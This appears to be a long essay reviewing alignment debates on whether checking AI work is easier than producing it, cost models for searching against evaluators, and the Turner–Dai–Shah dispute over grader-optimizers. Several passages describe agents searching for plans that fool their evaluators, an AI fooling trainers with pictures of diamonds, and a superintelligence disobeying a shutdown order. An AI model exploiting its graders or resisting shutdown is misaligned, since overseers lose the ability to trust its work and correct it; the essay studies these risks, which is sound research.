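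So the difficulty of checking a task isn't always fixed. People can often change what they ask for until the answer is easy to check, as Leike proposes to do by rejecting work that comes without evidence. But they need to know what to exclude, and what remains has to meet their needs. A website can do without raw HTML, but it is less clear that alignment research can do without its hard-to-check parts, since nobody chose the problem for being easy to check.

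### Defects that buyers do not look for

Wentworth makes a wider claim in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He expects that if he researched a random thing he had bought for his house, such as a keyboard, a water bottle, a desk or a refrigerator, it would usually turn out to be bad in some way he hadn't noticed, and he would gladly have paid for a better version. Buyers don't avoid defects they don't notice, so makers have no reason to spend money removing them. He thinks this is normal for most goods. He expects that alignment research delegated to AI will also be bad in ways people don't see, because they won't know what to look for. He gives Christiano's view of verification almost no chance of being right, but he gives delegation itself a significant chance of working.

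One commenter had the opposite experience, mostly discovering clever decisions he hadn't appreciated when he learns more about a popular product. He added that a buyer has little time and wants a product that improves her life, which it can do even if a long study would find ways to make it better. He also thought Wentworth was answering the wrong claim. Christiano says judging a thing is easier than making one of the same complexity, and a buyer who misses three defects in a refrigerator is still far better at judging refrigerators than at building them.

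That distinction resolves part of the dispute, because checking can be much easier than producing and still be unreliable. A refrigerator with three hidden defects can still keep food cold and be worth buying, but a single hidden defect might make an alignment method worthless, and its users would trust it anyway. Christiano's comparison helps determine whether delegation saves work, while Wentworth's worry concerns whether the result is safe to rely on.

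When a commenter asked how anyone could test the claim about goods, Wentworth said that it was very testable, but that testing it would take a lot of work because each product needs its own investigation. He had already done one such investigation by then.

### The air conditioner test

In 2022 Wentworth found that the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon, with 4.7 stars out of 5, was a portable model with a single hose. As he explains in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds…*, such a unit takes in air from the room, cools some of it, and uses the rest to carry heat out through the hose. Outside air, which is usually hot, then leaks into the house to replace the air blown out. A second hose avoids this by supplying outdoor air to carry off the heat. None of the reviews he saw, even the one-star reviews, mentioned the problem. He concluded that industries are full of serious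 defects that persist because customers don't notice them, and that a slow arrival of powerful AI would therefore do little to help people fix its worst problems.

Christiano doubted the physics. He put the loss of efficiency from using one hose at 25–30%, and thought many buyers were reasonably trading that for convenience. He explained his reasoning in a comment on *Preregistration* (2022), the post in which Wentworth announced a test. Every unit of air that leaves through the hose removes heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room, and the outdoor air that replaces it brings heat back in the same way. So

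share of cooling lost = (outside temperature − inside temperature) / (exhaust temperature − inside temperature)

With 90°F outside, 80°F inside and exhaust at 130°F, this comes to 10/50, or 20%.

Christiano cited two evaluators, and Wentworth found fault with both. The review site Wirecutter tested the same unit with one hose and with two and found little difference, but it measured the temperature only within six feet of the machine. The US Department of Energy's rating counts the leaking air, but it gives 80% of the weight to a test in which the outdoor air is only 3°F warmer than the room, so the leak has little effect.

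Wentworth planned to attach a cardboard second hose to his own unit and compare how far below the outdoor temperature it could cool a bedroom with one hose and with two. He was about 90% confident that the second hose would increase this temperature difference by at least 50%, and his median guess was that it would double it. Christiano's figure implied an increase of 33–43%. Wentworth published the outcome in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*.

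| Measure | One hose | Two hoses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees below outdoors, low fan (announced measure) | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| Degrees below outdoors, high fan (announced measure) | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| Degrees below the room with the unit off, high fan | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | 96% |
| The same, adjusted for a cooler evening | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | 63% |

On the announced measure, both men were wrong. But with the air conditioner off, the bedroom was still 13.1°F cooler than the outdoors, perhaps because the rooms next door were cooler or because an hour was too short for the bedroom to warm up. Most of the "cooling" in the first two rows therefore did not come from the air conditioner. Wentworth switched to the third row, which agreed with his guess. He warned readers to be suspicious of an analysis he had chosen after seeing the data, and they were. He had measured the room with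 the unit off in the evening, when it was 82°F outside instead of 85–88°F. One commenter's correction for this difference gives the last row and brings the gain on low fan to about 30%. Another commenter, who had worked on federal efficiency rules, said that each run should have lasted more than a day because a building takes about that long to respond to a change in temperature.

Christiano said the experiment hardly changed his estimate, but he revised it for other reasons. The exhaust was much cooler than he had assumed, which increased the estimated loss, and he had overlooked a point about how much extra outdoor air leaks in, which roughly halved the loss. After also allowing for humidity, he estimated a loss of 35–40%, which means that a second hose increases cooling by 54–67%. Wentworth thought a second hose about doubled the cooling. They had started further apart, and most of their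 remaining disagreement was about the customers.

Wentworth noted that a hose costs at most $20 and the unit $300–500, so anyone who understood the problem would pay for a second hose. A commenter who had knowingly bought a one-hose unit replied that it was cheaper and that he had only one hose to hook up each day. He also listed what a real two-hose design needs, including another fan, more ducting and room for a second opening in the window. Someone else found that only three of 694 models at a large Dutch retailer had two hoses, and took this as proof that the market gives people what they need. But Wentworth would predict the same result if customers don't notice the defect, so the count doesn't favor either view.

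The episode is good evidence that products can be hard to check. A review site, a federal rating and a publicly planned test all measured something other than what people wanted to know. But the episode is weak evidence about how common hidden defects are. Wentworth argued that they can't be rare, or he wouldn't have found one, but he was looking for an example among thousands of products and had said beforehand that the case was cherry-picked. Nothing in the episode suggests that judging an air conditioner is harder than designing one. Christiano drew the opposite lesson from his own mistake. He hadn't thought of the point about leaking air but recognized that it was right when someone else raised it, and he connected this to his view that verification is easier than generation.

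### Problems that nobody can write down

The air conditioner test at least had something definite to measure, the temperature of a room. In a comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that most real problems lack such a standard and so fall outside NP. His example is finding the refrigerator that is best for him by his own long-term values. To make this a problem in NP, he would have to write down a test that only the best refrigerator passes, and he has no idea how. A perfect simulation of himself wouldn't help, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses is the same as his long-term values. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof rested on the right assumptions about those values.

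In another of Wentworth's examples, the standard is clear but the information is missing. A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product, which works only if every part is right. It fails at launch, and an evaluator has to judge whether the worker who made the backup connector did his job. Suppose each worker gets his part right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The product then works only 37% of the time, and a failure raises the chance that this worker was at fault from 1% to just 1.6%. The evaluator learns almost nothing about his work from the outcome, and finding the faulty part would be a large project in itself. Leike's managers, who learn from whether the software crashed, are in a much better position. Wentworth says a reader of a single medical paper has a similar problem, because she can look for signs of bad statistics or invented data but can't reliably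 tell whether the result is correct.

Another commenter objected that Wentworth was using "problem" in two senses. Some well-defined problems seem to lie outside NP, such as counting all the ways to satisfy a logical formula. Choosing a refrigerator isn't in NP either, but only because nobody has stated it as a mathematical question, so complexity theory doesn't apply to it. The objection is correct, and it limits what the example can prove. A manufacturer trying to build the best refrigerator for Wentworth doesn't know his long-term values any better than he does. Without a clear standard, producing and checking both become harder, and the example doesn't show which is affected more.

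In his last example, producing is indeed easier than checking. He hires a contractor to write part of an app and receives a large amount of C code. Tools can prove that code meets a specification, but writing the specification would take him at least as much work as writing the code, if he understood what he wanted well enough to write one at all. A commenter added that producing can be easier more generally, because programmers can stick to methods they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever the author chose to do. Reviewers usually send back code that is too hard to follow, and another commenter thought that a good reviewer would rarely be sure about code that was wrong. But he admitted that bugs still get through, and that the outcome then depends on whether the rest of the system can tolerate them.

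## The case that competition favors searching against an evaluator

A company deciding how to build an AI system needs checking to be cheap enough for the work it sells, whether or not checking is generally easier than producing. It can judge this separately for each kind of task.

### What a correct answer costs

Suppose a model's answers cost g each to generate and v each to check, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. Suppose also that the verifier never makes a mistake. The company generates and checks one answer after another until the verifier accepts one. That takes 1/p tries on average, and every try costs g + v, so

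expected cost per correct answer = (g + v) / p

If a human expert charges H for a correct answer, the search is cheaper when this cost is below H, which means

v < pH − g

Suppose a company can generate answers for $0.10 each, 2% of them are right, and an expert charges $400 for a correct answer. If an automated test checks each answer for $0.01, a correct answer costs an average of $0.11 / 0.02, or $5.50. If a technician has to check each answer for $30, a correct answer costs an average of $1,505, and the company would do better to hire the expert. Each check costs about a thirteenth of the expert's fee, but the company needs 50 checks, on average, to find one correct answer.

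So a check has to cost less than roughly p times the cost of producing the work. Here p is one fiftieth, which puts the limit at $7.90 per check. By the same rule, the researcher who takes 12 hours to judge a paper and 1,000 to write one saves time by delegating to an AI system only if more than 1.2% of its papers are good.

| Case | Cost per try | Success rate | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
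| $0.01 check | $0.11 | 2% | $5.50 |
| $7.90 check | $8.00 | 2% | $400 |
| $30 check | $30.10 | 2% | $1,505 |
| $30 check, free generation | $30.00 | 2% | $1,500 |
| $30 check, better generator | $30.10 | 10% | $301 |
| $30 check after a $0.01 screen | $3.65 | 2% | $182.50 |

Cheaper generation hardly helps when people do the checking, as the fourth row shows. With the one-cent test, generation makes up $5.00 of the $5.50, so a fall in the price of running models cuts the company's costs almost in proportion. A better generator helps in both cases. Even with a $30 check, the search costs less than the expert once p passes about 7.5%.

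The last row adds an automatic screen that discards nine out of ten wrong answers and no right ones, so the technician sees only about 12 answers in every 100. Even if the screen also discarded half the right answers, the cost would be $335. A company that can't automate the whole check can therefore gain a lot by automating part of it.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using an average success rate can understate the cost. If p is 3.9% on half the problems and 0.1% on the other half, the average is still 2%. But with the one-cent check, the average cost per correct answer is $56 instead of $5.50, because the hard problems cost $110 each. As p approaches zero, the cost grows without limit. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work that makes the same point, that selection can improve a model only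 if it already gives right answers with more than negligible probability.

Training can raise the success rate, p. Suppose a developer uses a million tries in training and raises p from 2% to 40%. With the one-cent check, those tries cost $110,000, and each correct answer then costs $0.28. With the $30 check, they cost $30.1 million, and each correct answer then costs $75.25, well below the expert's $400. The developer would have to sell about 93,000 answers at the expert's price to recover the money, not counting the cost of updating the model. Training against an evaluator can therefore be profitable even when the check is expensive, but only if the market is large.

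### Verifier's law

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, makes a general claim about which tasks AI will learn. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
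2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The verdict matches the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, so that the reward is continuous.

Wei's main reason is that neural networks learn through many small adjustments, and these conditions allow many adjustments that each carry a lot of information. A check that takes three seconds can run 28.8 million times a day on 1,000 machines. Wei's example at the other extreme is a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

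In the cost formula, speed and parallel checking keep v low and let the search finish in a reasonable time. The formula assumes agreement and low noise when it assumes a perfect verifier. A continuous reward raises p, because partial success shows where to look next. A six-digit lock has a million combinations, and someone who learns only whether it opened needs half a million tries on average. If the lock also showed how many digits were right, he could change one digit at a time and open it in fewer than 60 tries.

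Wei grants that most benchmarks don't meet the last condition, because they mark each answer right or wrong. He suggests averaging the marks over many problems. That gives the model a graded score, but it doesn't show which of two failed attempts at one problem came closer.

People can also create a gap by preparing for a task. Wei's examples are an answer key, which makes it trivial to check the final answer to a competition problem, and a test suite, which saves a reviewer from reading the code. A list of famous Dutch soccer players helps less with checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", because some answers will be players who aren't on the list.

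The company can spread the cost of preparation over all the answers it sells. If a $50,000 test suite replaces the technician, each correct answer costs $394.50 less than the expert charges, and the suite pays for itself after 127 correct answers.

An answer key also requires that someone has already solved the problem, so it is useful mainly for training, in the hope that the model will then do well on problems without a key. Other evaluators can check answers that nobody has seen before. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size, the kind of problem Google built AlphaEvolve to search on. A computer can check any proposed arrangement, so it doesn't matter whether the system does well on other problems.

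### What "proportional" could mean

Wei gives no scale for ease or for verifiability, so his law can't be an equation. He says that ease depends on whether a task has the five properties, but counting them wouldn't measure ease. A task that lacks only agreement on what is good isn't 80% as easy to train on as one with all five, because the developer may not know what to reward.

When generation is nearly free, a correct answer costs v/p, where v is the cost of a check and p is the success rate. Halving v therefore doubles the number of correct answers a company can buy with the same budget, as long as p stays the same. But p can differ greatly between two tasks whose checks are equally cheap.

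The law is probably most useful when read as a ranking. On that reading, if two tasks are otherwise equally hard, the one that is easier to verify is easier to train on. An experimenter could test this by training the same model on the same task with evaluators that differ in speed or accuracy. If a much noisier evaluator worked nearly as well as an accurate one, the law would be a poor guide to how much verifiability matters, even if more verifiability always helped a little.

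Solvable, easily checked problems that AI can't learn to solve would count against the law more directly. The claim that AI "will" solve them has no deadline, but Wei also predicts that in the next few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions. Factoring shows why he needs all five. A wrong guess at the factors of Cook's 2,000-digit product is quick to reject but gives no hint of how close it came. Factoring therefore fails the condition of continuous reward, and if AI still can't factor such numbers, that would count only against the shorter version of the law.

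Success on tasks that are hard to verify would also count against the law. For example, people disagree about what good prose is, yet language models learned to write fluently mostly by predicting the next word of human text. A defender of the law could reply that a computer can instantly check each predicted word against the text. But then any task with enough recorded examples would count as verifiable, and the law would rule out very little.

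Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He also notes that benchmarks failing any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, which is the kind of selection Wentworth describes for outsourced work. Because few popular benchmarks are hard to verify, nobody can compare how fast AI has progressed on hard-to-verify and easy-to-verify benchmarks.

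### Why learning an evaluator first can help

Cost isn't the only reason to train against an evaluator. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, study how much a model can learn from a limited number of human judgments. Their data are pairs of answers to the same question, with a record of which answer people preferred. A developer can train on such pairs in two ways:

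- **Direct training.** The developer adjusts the model to make the preferred answers more likely and the others less likely.
- **Training through an evaluator.** The developer first uses the pairs to train a *reward model*, which learns to predict which answer people prefer, and then uses its scores for the main model's new answers as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Training through an evaluator usually works better, which is puzzling. The reward model contains no information about people's preferences that wasn't in the pairs, and nobody judges the new answers. Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the detour achieves nothing. Leaving out some technical conditions, the argument is:

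1. Both methods assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is an answer's score. Equal scores give 50%.
2. Direct training uses the model's own probabilities as scores. If the model gives answer A with probability π(A), then r(A) = log π(A). Training finds the π whose scores fit the pairs best.
3. The reward model also learns the scores that fit the pairs best. If it can represent exactly the same scores as the models in step 2, it arrives at log π(A) too.
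4. Reinforcement learning, with a bonus for varied answers, produces a model that gives answer A with probability proportional to e^r(A). Since e^(log π(A)) = π(A), this is the model that direct training had already found.

In their experiments, though, the detour helped. They trained small Pythia language models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same starting model, human preferences and training algorithm for both methods. For the detour, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. The detour raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, by about 10–12 points, and by a similar amount when they trained on only part of the preference data.

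Their explanation is that judging a summary takes a simpler rule than writing one. In their maze example, a learner can learn what counts as success from just some paths that reach the exit without going through a wall. To learn directly how to walk the maze, it needs examples that show which way to turn in every cell. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to learn complicated ones. Training the reward model therefore produces a simple rule, and reinforcement learning has to consider only the models that do best by some simple rule, while direct training has to find a good model among all those the network could represent.

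Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. If judging summaries is simpler than writing them, a small evaluator should be enough, and a much smaller reward model did select summaries about as well as one the size of the writer. They then asked for two-word summaries, which should be about as simple to write as to judge, and the advantage of using an evaluator shrank to about one point. Finally, they scored summaries by how many words matched a human-written summary in the same order. An evaluator would have to store the human summaries to do this well, and a writer that had them could copy them. Using an evaluator brought no improvement in this test.

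GPT-4o, rather than people, supplied the preferences for the two-word summaries. That probably doesn't explain the result, because the detour had still helped on full-length summaries when GPT-4o supplied those preferences too. The evidence comes from small models and one kind of task, and Swamy and colleagues say only that it fails to refute their explanation. They expect a larger advantage on long tasks that need planning, but they didn't test any.

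If the theory is right, a developer who trains an evaluator gets more out of the same human judgments than a rival who trains a system directly on them. The theory also predicts that this advantage disappears with unlimited data, because the examples would then show what to do in every situation.

### The fair fight

Turner accepts the use of an evaluator in training, but in several 2022 posts he argued against building grader-optimizers because they would look for plans that fool their evaluators. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, replied that competition would favor such search. Suppose one developer builds an AI that examines all possible plans and picks the one with the highest score, or comes as close to this as it can, and another developer builds an AI that doesn't. The second AI, Dai wrote, will "lose a fair fight", such as economic competition in which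 both start with equal abilities and resources. He concluded that it would be nice if making AI safe didn't require giving up this kind of search.

In *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner (2022) again answers that such a search wastes computation because the agent has to defend its evaluator against its own search.

Another commenter objected that no useful AI would pick the single highest-scoring plan, because estimates of the distant future are so uncertain that the top score would mostly reflect error. The commenter argued that a better agent would choose at random, giving higher-scoring plans a higher probability. Dai replied that he didn't see why his argument wouldn't apply to that agent too. His claim is about how strongly an AI searches and doesn't depend on the exact rule for choosing.

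Another commenter said that people may build AI systems that generate several plans and choose the best, or that systems may learn to do this internally. The commenter thought such systems could tend to take power away from humanity, but knew of no safe algorithm that could replace planning. Avoiding these systems might be fine if planning isn't very useful, or if everyone could be persuaded not to build them. Otherwise, the commenter wrote, people would have to learn how to "capture the benefits of planning without being dangerous".

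### What the argument assumes

The argument from competition holds only if more search keeps making an AI more capable. With a perfect evaluator, an extra candidate never hurts, because the system can ignore a worse one, but it may not help much. At a success rate of 2% per try, 50 tries find a right answer 64% of the time, 100 tries 87% and 200 tries 98%, so a rival who makes 2,000 tries gains little more. Dai's argument is more convincing for tasks without a ceiling, such as designing a faster chip or a better trading strategy, where a stronger search may keep finding improvements.

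Search also needs a good enough evaluator, and the cost formula assumed a perfect one. If the evaluator accepts some wrong answers, a longer search has more chances to find one of them. In competition, though, how good the evaluator must be depends on what customers notice. A layperson can quickly see whether a website like Instagram is working, as Wei says, but not whether it is secure. A developer whose evaluator misses security flaws can therefore win customers with an unsafe product, and may lose no sales for years.

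Finally, the argument requires that rivals cannot get the same gains another way. If the theory of Swamy and colleagues is right, a developer with far more human data could do as well by direct training. A rival might also train on the answers found by someone else's search, without running the search itself. Feng and colleagues show that some improvement is possible without an outside evaluator or known correct answers. They had three small models answer mathematics problems in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and treated the last answer as the group's answer. Each model then trained on its own answers, with larger updates where its answer helped less to predict the group's. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the test. This is a weak counterexample, because the gains are modest and the group's answer partly serves as an evaluator.

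Dai doubted that there was a way around search, and asked whether an AI designed along Turner's lines would have to search as much as a whole human society does to be equally competent. A critic of *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* argued similarly that any highly capable AI must select its plans very strongly, however it works inside. If so, a rival design without an explicit evaluator would still need strong selection, and its plans would still turn out badly if it selected them for slightly the wrong thing.

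Even if all of this holds, Dai's conclusion is about competitors who start out equal, and real ones rarely do. A developer with twice its rivals' computing power could search less thoroughly than they do and still sell a better product. A rule that limited every developer's search equally would also remove the disadvantage of holding back, at least among developers who obeyed it.

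## The case that searching against an evaluator is wasteful

Turner replied that Dai's claim about a fair fight seemed "exactly backwards". His argument starts with what an agent wants, because he thinks an AI that cares about the task itself avoids most of the effort of defending an evaluator against its own search.

### Caring about the work or the grade

A grader-optimizer is an agent whose main or only aim is a high score from an evaluator. An agent can use an evaluator without being one. If Turner thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he has graded five plans, but he wants a good day with his brother. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun. A trick that made him overrate a dull plan would then serve his goal as well as a good day out.

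His main illustration is a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. Suppose she could give him either of two motives. "Value-child" cares about working hard and behaving well. "Evaluation-child" cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, and he predicts her ratings with a mental model of her. At first the two boys act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and without realizing it she rates plans a little higher when they put her son near the teacher. Evaluation-child notices this, works a little less and spends more time around the gym. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might discover that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard while tilting his head 63 degrees makes his model of her output a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to look for such scribbles, because drawing them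 gets no work done.

Value-child still plans. In Turner's account of value-child's first morning at school, his friends are talking about a video game, and he predicts that the conversation will lead him to daydream about it in math class. He leaves, on the pretext of asking another boy about the homework. He has compared two futures by how much he would learn in each, without considering how highly he would rate them.

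Turner's objection applies even if nobody can tamper with the evaluator. If the score were how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while, an agent aiming for a high score would look for plans that would fool him. The objection doesn't apply to using an evaluator to reward an agent in training.

Turner accepts that checking is easier than producing, other things being equal, but he thinks the advantage disappears when the producer knows how the checker works and designs plans to get past it. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even for an evaluator that is reasonably smarter than the agent. He expects the same trouble with simple goals, such as planting flowers, as with human values. He makes an exception for agents with only a few possible actions,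 because they have little room for tricks. Nobody can fool an evaluator that approves exactly one plan either, such as sitting on a particular chair and chewing gum in a particular way, but its designer must already know the plan, so it doesn't help people who want plans they couldn't have thought of themselves.

### Paying for attack and defense

Extra options are usually harmless, but Turner thinks this changes when they include every possible plan. An agent with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ plans, and some of them will score well only because they trigger an error in the evaluator. A search through all of them will find the worst of these errors. Turner imagines a panel of people with 5,000 years to assess each plan, and he expects that some plan would impair their thinking and lead them to give it an enormous score.

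The developer therefore uses resources on a search that finds such plans and on an evaluator strong enough to reject them. Turner compares this to a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

He would instead have the agent steer its own search. One commenter explained that an agent can consider what would happen if it looked for plans in a certain way, just as it can consider what would happen if it carried out a certain plan. If it understands its own weaknesses, it will predict that grading every possible plan and taking the top one would give it a plan that fools it. It will then reject that way of searching for the same reason it rejects any other bad idea.

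Turner sketched a program for an agent that wants diamonds:

1. The agent starts with the plan of doing nothing and predicts how many diamonds that would produce.
2. It thinks of five changes to the plan, drawing on what it has learned about getting diamonds.
3. It predicts the results of each change and adopts the first one that should produce more diamonds.
4. It repeats this until it can't think of an improvement, and then acts. The plan may be to search again in a different way, for example by researching how to make diamonds.

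Such an agent considers a few plans, most of them close to things it already understands. Turner says he rarely considers more than three plans himself, and that most of the work goes into coming up with them.

How much this would save depends on how close a real system comes to a full search, because no computer could grade all 10²⁰ plans in a reasonable time (at a billion a second it would take about 3,200 years). A commenter asked Turner why a wider search wouldn't be worth the effort of hardening the evaluator, since it also reaches more good plans. Turner narrowed his claim in reply. He said that once somebody has hardened the evaluator, evaluation-child and value-child should need about the same amount of computation, and that the extra effort is the designer's work in hardening it. He added that an agent with values of its own can consider just as many sensible plans. The commenter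 still didn't see how such an agent could safely widen its search from a few plans to many, or why this would be easier than starting with all plans and excluding the bad ones.

Turner's answer weakens the economic argument, because a developer can spread a one-time cost over many sales. If hardening an evaluator costs $10 million and the wider search makes each answer worth $2 more, the hardening pays for itself after five million answers, which a large AI company could sell. Turner would reply that no amount of money buys an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent agent. But a product's evaluator only has to withstand the search that the product runs, and hardening it against a weak or narrow search may be affordable.

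### Selecting for noise

Jacob Cannell, a commenter who founded a company that rents out computing power, told Dai that no useful AI would pick the single highest-scoring plan. He reasoned that a planner's predictions get worse the further ahead it looks, because it has to approximate and the world is partly unpredictable. Each plan's score is therefore its true value plus an error, and the highest-scoring of many plans probably has a large error in its favor. This problem can arise even if no agent is trying to fool the evaluator.

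The weighted random choice that Cannell prefers follows a rule called softmax:

probability of choosing a plan ∝ e^(score / T)

T sets how random the choice is. At T = 1, the agent picks the better of two plans 73% of the time if their scores differ by one point, and 99.995% of the time if they differ by ten. So softmax differs from strict maximizing mainly when the scores are close. Dai's counterexample was a superintelligent AI with a flawed goal, deciding whether to obey a shutdown order. It would expect to achieve far more of its goal by staying on, so softmax would make it disobey almost as reliably as a strict maximizer. Softmax doesn't help against a large error either, since a plan that scores ten points too high has the same chance of being chosen as if that score were correct.

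An agent can also correct for noise and still maximize, by lowering each score according to its uncertainty and then choosing the plan with the highest corrected score. Turner knew of this remedy and objected that it requires the agent to know how large its errors are. A very wide search will find the plans for which the agent misjudges its errors most. This is a good objection to extremely wide searches, but the remedy is still useful for moderate ones. The noise argument therefore shows that an efficient planner shouldn't trust raw scores, which is a weaker conclusion than the one Cannell drew.

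Cannell also drew the hopeful conclusion that small mistakes in specifying a goal matter less if the distant future is very uncertain, because long-range plans for almost any goal then come down to gaining knowledge, resources and influence. His essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* calls this "empowerment" and measures it by how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. Dai read Cannell's explanation and still didn't see how it answered him. The essay acknowledges that if selfish and altruistic AI systems pursue the same intermediate goals, people may be unable to tell them apart by what they say and do. An evaluator that judges only behavior would have the same difficulty.

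Other commenters suggested keeping the search close to ordinary plans by sampling from the plans that would normally come to mind and favoring those that should work.

One commenter argued that sampling of this kind is itself a form of maximizing, with a charge for being unusual. Suppose P(x) is the probability that plan x would ordinarily come to mind, and U(x) is its score. The agent chooses a new set of probabilities to make the average score as high as possible, minus a penalty for departing from P. The best choice is

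new probability of x ∝ P(x) · e^U(x)

Another commenter gave a counterexample in which someone wants GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to write a 600-token essay praising a company. Sampling one token at a time, as language models normally do, should produce a reasonable essay. Searching all possible texts for the one to which the model assigns the highest probability might instead produce "good good good" for the whole length. Someone replied that the formula describes the best set of probabilities, not the single best text.

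The penalty protects the agent from a strange plan only if the plan's score isn't too high. A plan that is a billion times less likely to come to mind than an ordinary one needs a score only about 21 points higher to become equally likely. The size of the penalty sets the scale of those points. One reply called the penalty a dial that trades safety against capability, not a solution to the safety problem. Competing developers could each weaken the penalty to gain capability.

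### The search that remains

Dai replied to Turner that an agent that rules out most plans still looks for the best of the rest, and could find a bad one among them. People already search in the limited way Turner recommends, and they still fall for scams and join cults. Turner answered that in most such cases somebody else had designed the idea to win them over. Dai thought many crazy religions and ideologies had come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner conceded that dangerous thoughts now seemed more common than he had assumed, but he didn't think this made a search over all plans any safer.

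Dai described his own planning as a tradeoff. Searching more widely makes him more likely to find an unusually good plan, but also more likely to fool himself. One response is to improve his judgment so that he can safely search more widely. On this view, making an evaluator harder to fool leads to better plans, and Turner's toaster is a poor comparison because the refrigerator in that analogy adds nothing to the toast.

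Dai also pointed to charitable funders, who read many proposals, including some written to exploit them. Funders respond by reviewing more carefully rather than concluding that grantmaking is hopeless. Turner agreed that they should, because the world is full of people who want money and status. But he said that someone designing a charitable system from scratch would be foolish to fill it with agents whose only aim is to impress the funders. This advice is sensible if the designer can choose the agents' motives. Rohin Shah's reply is mainly about whether AI developers can do that.

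### Values can be wrong too

Shah, an alignment researcher, agreed that an agent that wants high grades has a reason to trick its evaluator, but he objected to comparing it with a value-child who had learned the right values. The mother might instead raise a boy who values challenging work and enrolls in harder and harder courses while his grades keep falling.

The same can happen to an AI that is supposed to want diamonds. Suppose that during training it holds a picture of diamonds up to the camera, and its trainers mistake them for real diamonds and reward it. It may then learn to want pictures of diamonds, or it may learn to want pretty, transparent rocks and later cover the universe in quartz. In both cases the trainers were the evaluator, and their mistake became part of what the AI wants.

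Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. He described a person's love of candy as thousands of small habits, such as reaching for candy when they see it or salivating at the word when hungry. The person would still love candy without the salivating habit. Shah answered that he was worried about wrong habits, not missing ones. A person who lacks one candy habit still gets candy, but an AI that wants pictures of diamonds doesn't get diamonds.

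Another participant suggested that grader-optimization must be harder to get right. The developer has to give the agent the intended aim in either case, but if that aim is a high grade, the grades also have to be right. Shah thought the size of the errors matters more than how many kinds there are. He would be happy with an AI that had his present values, even though they differ somewhat from those he would hold after long reflection.

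Shah also thought Turner was assuming an evaluator with too little information. If an AI proposes to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, an evaluator given only the proposal is easy to fool, because it can't determine what the sequence is for. A better evaluator would also be given the reasoning that led to the proposal, and perhaps the AI's whole training history. It would reject any plan that made the AI much smarter without improving the evaluator to match. Shah granted that nobody yet knows how to make sure an evaluator understands everything that went into a plan. But a developer who wants to instill values needs the same understanding during training, to avoid rewarding the picture of diamonds. Giving the evaluator more information would also make each check take more compute, which matters for a product that runs many of them.

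Turner called grader-optimizing designs wasteful because they work against themselves. Shah thought an agent with its own values could have this problem too. His example is an AI that runs so many diamond factories that saving 0.001% of their energy would be an enormous gain. It finds a method that saves this much but leaves impurities in the stones. It then has to decide whether they still count as diamonds, which means defending its idea of a diamond against its own clever suggestion. Turner replied that this AI tries to avoid mistakes about diamonds, while a grader-optimizer looks for mistakes in the grading.

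Shah replied that an agent that wants only high grades isn't making a mistake by its own standards when it fools the evaluator. It's a mistake only for the developer or customer who wanted diamonds, and they bear the waste. This is a problem for the argument about efficiency. An agent that wants diamonds has a reason not to trick itself, because it would get fewer of them, but an agent that wants grades loses nothing by a successful trick, so being smarter or more efficient wouldn't lead it to stop.

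Shah also asked why Turner's program for the diamond agent wasn't a grader-optimizer, since it keeps whichever changes raise a predicted number of diamonds. Turner admitted he was still somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the line. His best answer was that the two kinds of agent would think of different plans. An agent that has succeeded by getting diamonds will mostly think of ways to get diamonds, while one that has succeeded by getting high grades will also have learned the grader's weaknesses and will think of ways to attack it. Experimenters could test this prediction about what training produces by comparing how often the two kinds of agent propose exploiting the grader.

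### Simple and static evaluators

Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, thought Turner's objection applied only to evaluators that are simple, never change, ignore whether a plan seems "sketchy", and have to judge an enormous range of plans. An evaluator could instead compare each plan with a billion remembered patterns and average their grades. It would work about as well without a few of those patterns, just as Turner's candy lover can do without a few habits.

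Byrnes also argued that what counts as an exploit depends on who is judging. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and builds an AI that wants them too, but the AI's idea of a diamond differs slightly from the programmer's. If the AI finds an easy way to make what it considers diamonds, it will think the idea is brilliant, while the programmer will call it an exploit. An AI that works for a grader's approval can go wrong in the same way, because the grader's idea of a diamond can also differ slightly from the programmer's. Byrnes thought Turner had only hidden the conflict by leaving the programmer out of his description of the AI.

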